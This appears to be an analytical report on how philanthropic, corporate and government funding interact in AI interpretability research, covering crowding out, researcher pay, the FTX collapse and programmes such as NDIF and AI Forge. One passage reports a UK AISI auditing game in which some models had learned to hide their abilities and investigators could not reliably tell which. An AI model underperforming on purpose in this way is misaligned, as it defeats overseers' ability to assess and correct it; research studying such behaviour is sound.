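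The displaced share can also be negative, which is called crowding in. If the grant displaces nobody and the four researchers' results lead the lab to hire one more person than planned, the share is −25% and the grant adds $1.25 million.

Counting dollars can mislead when labs spend more per person than universities do. If the lab would have spent $1.5 million on each of the two researchers, leaving their jobs unfilled cuts its spending by $3 million, three times the grant. Total spending then falls by $2 million, although the field has two more researchers. Whether it is better to count dollars or researchers depends on how much the work needs a lab's computing power.

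The field's gain also depends on where the freed money goes. If another donor would have given the same university $600,000 but gives it to a different interpretability group instead, the field still gains the full $1 million. If that donor spends it on pandemic preparedness, interpretability gains only $400,000, though the donor may be just as happy with the result.

### When researchers are scarce

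Even a grant that displaces no other funding may add little research if there is nobody left to hire. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, explains this with an identity in which E is research spending, N is the number of researchers and w is their average pay:

E = N × w

Suppose a field has 100 researchers earning $200,000 each, so total spending on pay is $20 million. A $1 million grant raises that total by 5%. If plenty of qualified people are willing to join at the current pay, the grant adds five researchers. If the number of researchers is fixed at 100, employers bid against each other until average pay reaches $210,000, and the grant adds none.

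Most cases lie in between. If each 1% rise in pay attracts 0.5% more researchers, about a third of the new money goes to extra people and two thirds to higher pay, so the grant adds between one and two researchers. If half the grant also replaces money a lab would have spent, only $500,000 is new, and about $167,000 of that buys additional research.

Interpretability grants are probably too small to raise pay this much, because the same people can work in many other parts of AI. The extra interpretability researchers would then mostly come from other AI research. A donor worried about advanced AI might consider that a benefit.

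### Did public money raise scientists' pay?

The best-known evidence for this effect comes from *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998), which compared US government research spending with scientists' and engineers' pay from 1968 to 1994. Between 1980 and 1984, during a defence build-up, federal research spending rose by 11% relative to the size of the economy. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%.

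Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such gains in pay. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore an unlikely explanation. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high, so a programme that seemed to add $30 million of research might have added only $20 million to $23 million. Companies that received no government money also had to pay their scientists more, which discouraged some private research.

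This probably applies to senior interpretability researchers, who are few and take years to replace. It applies less to beginners, who can do useful work after a few months of training. MATS turns away most applicants, so a donor could pay for more trainees without raising stipends if there were enough mentors.

Interpretability research also differs in how much of its money goes to computing. Romer reports that equipment accounted for only 5% to 7% of university research spending in the 1990s, while MATS budgets more for a fellow's computing than for the stipend. A small buyer can rent more processors without pushing up their price. Romer mainly recommended that governments train more scientists instead of only increasing demand for them. For donors, this favours funding training programmes and computing over bidding for people who already have several job offers.

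### Did public money replace private research?

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 33 sets of results from 35 years of research. Public funding replaced private spending overall in 11 of them:

| Level studied | Results | Found that public money replaced private money |
|---|---|---|
| Individual companies or parts of them | 19 | 9 |
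| Whole industries or countries | 14 | 2 |

The industry and country results probably make public funding look too good. A scientific breakthrough can lead governments and companies to spend more at the same time, even if neither influences the other. Higher pay for scientists also increases both kinds of spending without adding any research. But studies of single companies can make public funding look worse than it is, because they miss the benefits to other companies that use the research. David and colleagues doubted there was one right answer for such varied programmes.

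They also describe one way grants can displace company money. Officials who want a high success rate may fund projects that companies already expect to be profitable, and the companies then spend less of their own money on them. A donor who asks for quick, practical results from interpretability could make the same mistake.

Most of the 33 results concern government money paid to companies. According to Romer, for example, Scott Wallsten found that small US companies mostly used research grants in place of other funds. Such evidence is relevant to Open Philanthropy's grants to the startups Leap Labs and Guide Labs, but most interpretability grants went to universities and nonprofits. David and colleagues found only two studies of how publicly funded research at such institutions affected companies' spending. One found that in the drug industry, a 10% increase in the stock of public basic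 research led companies to spend about 5% more on their own research after six to eight years.

Later research on medicine has a stronger design. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks grant applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are of similar quality, so chance affects how much each research area receives. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2018) uses this chance variation to estimate what the money achieved. If an area has ten applications near the cut-off, five should succeed on average. If seven succeed, the area receives two more grants than expected, worth about $3.2 million at the average grant size.

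Across 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific field and year, an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. The researchers counted all patents on related subjects, including those that didn't cite NIH-funded work. If companies had simply cut back their own research in response to the grants, this total wouldn't have risen. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted.

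Interpretability grants could work similarly, since companies read public papers and build on them. But most NIH money pays for basic research that drug companies have less reason to do, while Anthropic and Goodfire publish a lot of basic interpretability research. An interpretability grantee is therefore more likely than an NIH grantee to duplicate a company's work. The medical benefits were also slow to appear. Only about 20% of NIH grants from 1980 to 1985 produced research that a patent cited within ten years, and interpretability research on language models is less than ten years old.

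Defence research provides the strongest evidence of crowding in. *The intellectual spoils of war?* (Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti, 2023) uses data on industries in many wealthy countries and individual companies in France. Governments often change defence spending for reasons unrelated to an industry's research prospects, so the researchers predicted how much of each change would go to each industry, then measured how companies' own research spending responded. For example, if aerospace normally received 40% of a country's defence research money, a national increase of $100 million would predict $40 million more for aerospace.

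On average, a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. They also employed more researchers, so the extra money didn't all go to higher pay.

These percentages can't be applied directly to interpretability. If donors gave $10 million in 2025 and the three largest labs spent $105 million, a 10% increase in grants would be $1 million, and a 5% to 6% increase in lab spending $5 million to $6 million. Each extra dollar from donors would then bring in more than five from labs, which is hard to believe. Defence ministries also buy the products that result from research, which gives companies a reason to invest that interpretability donors can't offer.

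Crowding in is therefore quite possible, but the best examples involve very large public programmes. The medical evidence suggests that crowding in is most likely when grants produce knowledge that companies can use but wouldn't have produced themselves.

### Grants fell while papers multiplied

Interpretability's history gives a rough test of how much the field depended on donors. The grant figures below come from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* and cover Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, except those for evaluations. The paper counts come from keyword searches of preprints.

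| Year | Grants | Interpretability papers | All AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | $10.8 million (projected) | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | No comparable figure | 657 | 3,813 |

Grants fell by 83% in two years while the number of interpretability papers tripled, then more than doubled in 2025. This suggests that by 2024 the field could grow without increasing support from its largest donor. Labs were expanding their teams, and academics could use open-weight models and free tools.

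However, recipients spend grants over several years. If they spent each year's grants evenly over that year and the next, their spending would have fallen by about half, from about $53 million in 2023 to $27 million in 2024, while the grants themselves fell by three quarters. Papers also take months to write, so many of those from 2024 would have used money awarded in 2022 or 2023. The increase in 2025 is harder to explain this way.

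The grant figures also cover all technical safety research, including training programmes, and interpretability may have fared better than other areas. Open Philanthropy's interpretability grant to Harvard was almost a tenth of the projected total for 2024. The size of the fall is uncertain because Open Philanthropy's figure for technical safety in 2024 was much higher, at about $50 million. If evaluations received $19 million of that, the other grants came to $31 million, half the 2022 level.

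Keyword counts are also crude. The interpretability search used terms such as "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" and "probing", so the count rises when researchers adopt a fashionable name for work they were already doing. It misses papers that Anthropic publishes only on its own website, and it counts a minor variation on a method the same as the original. The number of interpretability papers grew about eightfold between 2022 and 2025, slightly less than the number of AI safety papers overall, so growing interest in AI safety generally may have caused the increase.

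Even if the figures are accurate, they could mean either that donors had become unnecessary or that the papers of 2024 and 2025 were a delayed result of tools and training that donors had paid for earlier. Both are probably true to some extent. The table also can't show how many papers there would have been if grants had continued at their 2022 level.

Peter Favaloro, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, attributed its cutback to a shortage of grantmakers, so it doesn't seem to have cut back because companies had taken over. He added that Open Philanthropy had been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. This may be because labs had already hired many of the people who would have proposed them. If so, companies were displacing donors.

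### The FTX collapse

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its philanthropic fund stopped making grants. Between February and August that year, the fund had awarded AI safety projects $18.7 million in grants with named recipients, and perhaps $32 million in total. Some recipients later had to return money.

FTX's collapse is in some ways a better test than Open Philanthropy's decline, because the collapse had nothing to do with the quality of the research or with what companies were funding. The number of interpretability papers still rose by 54% the following year. But AI safety papers as a whole more than doubled, so interpretability might have grown faster if FTX's fund had survived. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in the month of the collapse, which brought so much new interest and money into AI that paper counts can't isolate the effect of losing the fund.

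Other donors may have replaced much of the lost money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants rose from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023. That $24.2 million increase is about three quarters of the $32 million, though some of it might have happened anyway. If donors give more when another donor fails, they probably also give less when that donor is generous, so each donor's grants raise total funding by less than the amount granted.

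The loss to interpretability was also fairly small. If a tenth of the $32 million would have gone to interpretability, the field lost $3.2 million, less than half the value of Open Philanthropy's labelled grants. The largest award to an organisation doing interpretability was probably the one to Redwood Research, which was about to leave the field anyway. Independent researchers with only a few months' income would have suffered much more, but we can't tell from a count of papers who gave up.

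Anthropic kept the money that FTX's founder and other investors had paid for its shares earlier that year, so the FTX fortune's largest contribution to interpretability may have survived FTX's collapse.

### Competition for staff

Companies now affect what donors can buy much more than donors affect companies. Meta offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years, according to Berkman Klein Center's *How Sky High AI Pay Warps Science* (2026). That averages $62.5 million a year, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's total technical safety grants in 2022, excluding evaluations. Hardly anyone in interpretability receives such offers, but competition for the most sought-after people can raise pay for others with similar skills.

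Training programmes face the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic pays its fellows more than three times the MATS stipend. A MATS fellow's stipend and computing cost $13,000 a month, so $1 million pays for 77 months of a fellow's time. If MATS matched Anthropic's pay, it would pay for about 40. MATS also provides housing and meals, so the real difference in pay is smaller.

Labs also compete with each other for staff. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were more likely to leave OpenAI and Google DeepMind for Anthropic than to move the other way (Fortune, 2025). Hiring an interpretability researcher from another lab enlarges the new employer's team but not the field. The field temporarily loses a researcher if the old employer enforces a noncompete agreement that keeps them out of work for several months.

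The same test therefore applies to investors' money as to grants. Several of Goodfire's researchers came from other interpretability teams. Some of them would probably have continued similar work elsewhere, so Goodfire added fewer interpretability researchers to the field than it hired. It contributed more to the field when it hired people from other fields or gave researchers computing power they couldn't have obtained elsewhere.

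Nonprofits have traditionally offered a sense of purpose in place of high pay, but labs can offer both. Fortune (2024) said safety work helped AI companies recruit, and suggested that the US government, which couldn't match their pay, might attract staff in the same way. Labs may find it harder to keep this appeal as they grow. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*, a source told Axios that Dario Amodei worried that new employees were joining for the money and not the mission.

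Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, argue that scientific institutions should compete with technology companies on integrity rather than pay. In interpretability, that could mean offering researchers the freedom to publish unwelcome results and to study any company's models. Some researchers would accept lower pay for this, though probably too few to match the labs' hiring.

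If Ryan Kidd of MATS is right that labs can't fill their vacancies, how much company-funded research a grant displaces depends heavily on whom it supports. A grant that keeps an experienced researcher at a university may leave a lab job empty. In that case, it affects who owns the research and whether it becomes public more than how much research gets done. A grant to train someone whom labs wouldn't yet hire displaces much less. Such cases were probably more common in 2022 than they are now, because Anthropic has since started training beginners itself.

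### Do donors avoid work that companies would fund?

None of the main donors appears to have published a rule against funding interpretability research that companies would support, and their decisions varied. Open Philanthropy gave grants to startups, and Decode Research asked Manifund's donors to help make Google's autoencoders easier to browse. But Schmidt Sciences largely excluded new types of sparse autoencoder from its 2026 call, which kept its money out of an area where labs had already spent heavily.

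It would be a mistake for donors to rule out all work that a company would fund, because they may want a public version of something a lab would keep private. But before making a grant, they could ask applicants which companies had offered to hire them or pay for the project, and estimate how much of the grant would replace company money. If 80% would, each dollar would add only 20 cents of research, so the project would have to be five times as valuable as one that displaced nothing to be equally worth funding.

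Coefficient Giving could check those estimates by finding out what happened to the interpretability projects it turned down after its 2025 call. If companies funded most of the good ones within a year, they would probably have paid for much of the research that similar grants support. If most of the applicants took jobs at labs and dropped their projects, the grants would have mattered more, because companies hired the people without replacing the research.

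## Government funding as a comparison

Governments, like companies, could substitute for donors. They pay for research without expecting a profit, and they were funding interpretability before most AI safety donors took an interest in it. If a public agency would have supported the same people, philanthropy mattered less than a comparison with companies alone suggests.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

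The clearest public investment in interpretability is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets researchers experiment on open-weight models too large for their own computers. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million award for NDIF to Northeastern University, where David Bau leads the project. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* dates the award from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028 and shows that NSF had committed $6.2 million by August 2025. The full award is larger than Open Philanthropy's eleven labelled interpretability grants combined.

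Large models are expensive just to load. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A high-end processor typically holds 80 gigabytes, so a research group needs at least 11 of them to load the model. At $2 per processor-hour, running them costs about $16,000 a month. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, although much better open models were available.

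NDIF keeps large models loaded and lets many people use them remotely. A researcher writes an experiment with a library called NNsight, which records the steps as an "intervention graph" instead of running them. The graph lists which activations to read, what to do with them and where to put the results. NDIF's server carries out these steps while the model runs and sends back only the values the researcher asked for. In one example, the experiment sets three neurons in a small Llama model to 10 while the model reads "The truth is the". This reverses the meaning of the model's answer, producing a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

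Within a single run, an experiment can't use an activation to change something that the activation depends on. For example, a researcher can copy a value from layer 5 into layer 20, but not from layer 20 into layer 5.

Several people can share one copy of a model because each graph affects only its own request, not the stored weights. Ten groups with separate copies of the largest Llama model would need at least 110 processors, while ten groups sharing one copy could manage with 11 if they were willing to wait. Anthropic's internal tool, Garcon, gives each user a separate copy, which a company can more easily afford.

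There is less evidence about who uses NDIF. Early testers tried the largest Llama model in a pilot, and ARENA's course materials include an NNsight tutorial. A 2026 presentation, *NDIF*, introduced the tools to neuroscientists by comparing them to experiments that disable part of a brain. The award also pays for training through a network of 63 universities and colleges. NSF's 2026 *NAIRR at 2 years* still describes what researchers "will be able to" do with NDIF, although the service was already open.

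### Did Open Philanthropy prepare the way?

Open Philanthropy first supported Bau's research on language models in November 2022, 18 months before the NSF award began. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues credit NSF with funding NDIF and NNsight, but also thank Open Philanthropy for supporting six of the paper's 20 authors, including Bau and Sam Marks. Manifund's donors supported a seventh. Neither of the two lead authors is among them. Donors therefore seem to have paid for some of the researchers involved with the platform, while NSF paid for the platform.

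The 2022 grant may also have helped Bau win the NSF award by giving him a team and results on language models. If the $562,128 grant raised his chance of winning by ten percentage points, it brought in an expected $900,000 of public money, more than the grant itself. But the ten points are a guess, and NSF would otherwise have spent the money on research in some other field.

Another government agency had already helped Bau build a strong record. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Its main aim was to help people understand and appropriately trust an AI system's decisions, not to reverse-engineer networks. But it also supported Bau's research at MIT, including a 2020 paper in which switching off certain neurons in an image generator removed the trees from its pictures. DARPA was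 funding Bau to study the insides of neural networks at least two years before Open Philanthropy was, and he might well have won the NSF award without Open Philanthropy's help.

### Donor money in a public programme

Open Philanthropy has added to public money directly. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for research on making AI systems safe, with $20 million to spend over two years, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of this.

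The effect of that $5 million depends on what NSF would have done alone. If NSF would have run the same programme with $15 million, the donor added $5 million to AI safety research. If NSF would have provided the full $20 million, the donor added nothing to the programme. If NSF wouldn't have started the programme at all, the donor's effect was $20 million. According to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, the call followed a year of negotiation, so NSF probably didn't have the same programme ready to launch without a partner.

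Very little of this money seems to have reached interpretability. The call mentioned that safety might require reverse-engineering models "in some instances". NSF then announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, on subjects such as power grids, self-driving cars and the reliability of reinforcement learning. It didn't describe any of them as interpretability research. Counting the full $20 million as public spending and the donor's $5 million as philanthropy would count that $5 million twice.

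### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attacks. This led to AI Forge, which DARPA runs with NSF and the government's AI testing centre. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out five interpretability challenges, which officials developed after a workshop with eight frontier AI companies in January 2026. The challenges include finding the internal causes of a model's decisions and tracing why an AI agent took a series of actions.

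Not all five challenges count as interpretability if the term means studying what happens inside a network. One is about explaining failures without access to the model's internals, and another is about judging scientific work done by AI. The programme's second list of challenges, as given in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, moved the scientific work to a new category and reduced interpretability to two items, predicting failures and establishing their causes.

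DARPA argues that industry underfunds these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. It hopes that early public research will make companies more willing to invest, which would be crowding in. But on its *AI Forge* page, it also promotes the programme to companies as a way to use "the brainpower of the nation's top university talent". Some of the money may therefore pay for research that the companies wanted anyway.

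By August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 institutions participating in the programme, but no active projects or published results. Projects in the first cycle could cost up to $1.5 million and last up to 12 months, and their results should normally be free for others to use.

### Britain and the headline sums

UK AISI has its own researchers who study models' internals. Joseph Bloom, who helped write the SAELens library, joined the institute to lead that work. In December 2025 its researchers published an auditing game with five models, some of which had learned to hide their abilities. Investigators couldn't reliably tell which ones. Methods that used the models' internals looked promising at first but produced false alarms.

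The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, which had grown to £27 million (about $36 million) by February 2026. Some of the money is private. The project covers about a dozen research areas, including interpretability.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a larger programme, Safeguarded AI, but its main goal is to prove mathematically that AI systems will behave safely. The headline sums for public AI safety programmes therefore say little about interpretability:

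| Programme | Headline sum | Share for interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million | Nearly all |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | None apparent in the first 11 projects |
| UK AISI | About $159 million | One team among many, and some grants |
| ARIA | About $74 million | Little or none |

Only NDIF's $9 million, about 3% of this $262 million, is clearly for interpretability. The British share has to be guessed. If it covers ten staff at $250,000 a year for three years ($7.5 million) and a tenth of the Alignment Project ($3.6 million), adding NDIF brings the total to about $20 million, within the $16 million to $30 million estimated for Open Philanthropy. This leaves out ordinary university grants and DARPA's earlier programme, so total public spending was probably higher. But any lead governments have over donors in interpretability funding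 is far smaller than the headline sums suggest.

### How governments and donors differ

Governments can make larger awards than philanthropies. NDIF's $9 million in 2024 was more than three times Open Philanthropy's largest labelled interpretability grant. NDIF also runs mainly on DeltaAI, a supercomputer that NSF had already paid for, and few donors would have had one to offer. But the gap in award size is shrinking, as Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution is about as much as the headline sum for UK AISI.

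Donors are often faster than government, but not always. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program took a year to negotiate, and NSF announced the first projects about eight months after the call opened in February 2023. Open Philanthropy took longer to go from call to grant with Bau at Northeastern, whose grant came 13 months after its 2021 call for proposals. Smaller donors provide the best examples of speed. Manifund's donors funded Timaeus in August 2023, before the Survival and Flourishing Fund did, and a grant that small would hardly justify the paperwork of a federal competition.

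Public programmes are more exposed to politics. When NSF announced NDIF in 2024, it linked the project to President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants that spring. NDIF survived, and NSF now presents it as part of work that supports Trump's Action Plan. The US AI Safety Institute also survived, but it was renamed in June 2025 (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*) and again later (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

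Private donors have also withdrawn funding suddenly. The FTX Future Fund collapsed within days in November 2022, and Open Philanthropy reduced its technical safety grants because it had too few grantmakers. A researcher with both public and private funding is safer than one who depends on either alone, because the two are unlikely to be cut for the same reason, such as an election or a cryptocurrency collapse.

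Only governments can compel a company to open its models. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. The Commission can use this power to enforce the law, but it doesn't give academics a way to do research. The US government has mostly relied on cooperation, and NDIF offers no access to closed models such as Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could offer a similar service without revealing their weights, but NSF's award didn't require them to. AI Forge promises university teams access to frontier models, though it asks first-round applicants to estimate "model credits", which may only let them send questions and read answers.

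Donors' clearest advantage over government is their willingness to fund people and ideas without a track record. Applicants to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had to define a precise safety property for a whole system and explain how they would demonstrate it. Researchers trying to find out what a few neurons do could rarely promise that kind of result. The programme also accepted proposals only from US universities and nonprofits. AI Forge is more restrictive, since only US universities and military academies are eligible and only citizens or permanent residents can lead projects.

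These rules would have excluded many of the people donors supported. Neel Nanda and Andy Arditi were independent researchers when donors funded them, and Johnny Lin had no academic post when he built Neuronpedia. Redwood Research, as a US nonprofit, could have applied to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but the programme didn't exist when Redwood got its first large grants in 2021.

Bau and Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, had university posts and could compete for public money. Governments paid for some of their most important interpretability work before AI safety donors became involved. A philanthropic grant may still have let an established professor do more ambitious work or take on more students, but government funding was a realistic alternative for professors like them and not for Nanda, Arditi or Lin.
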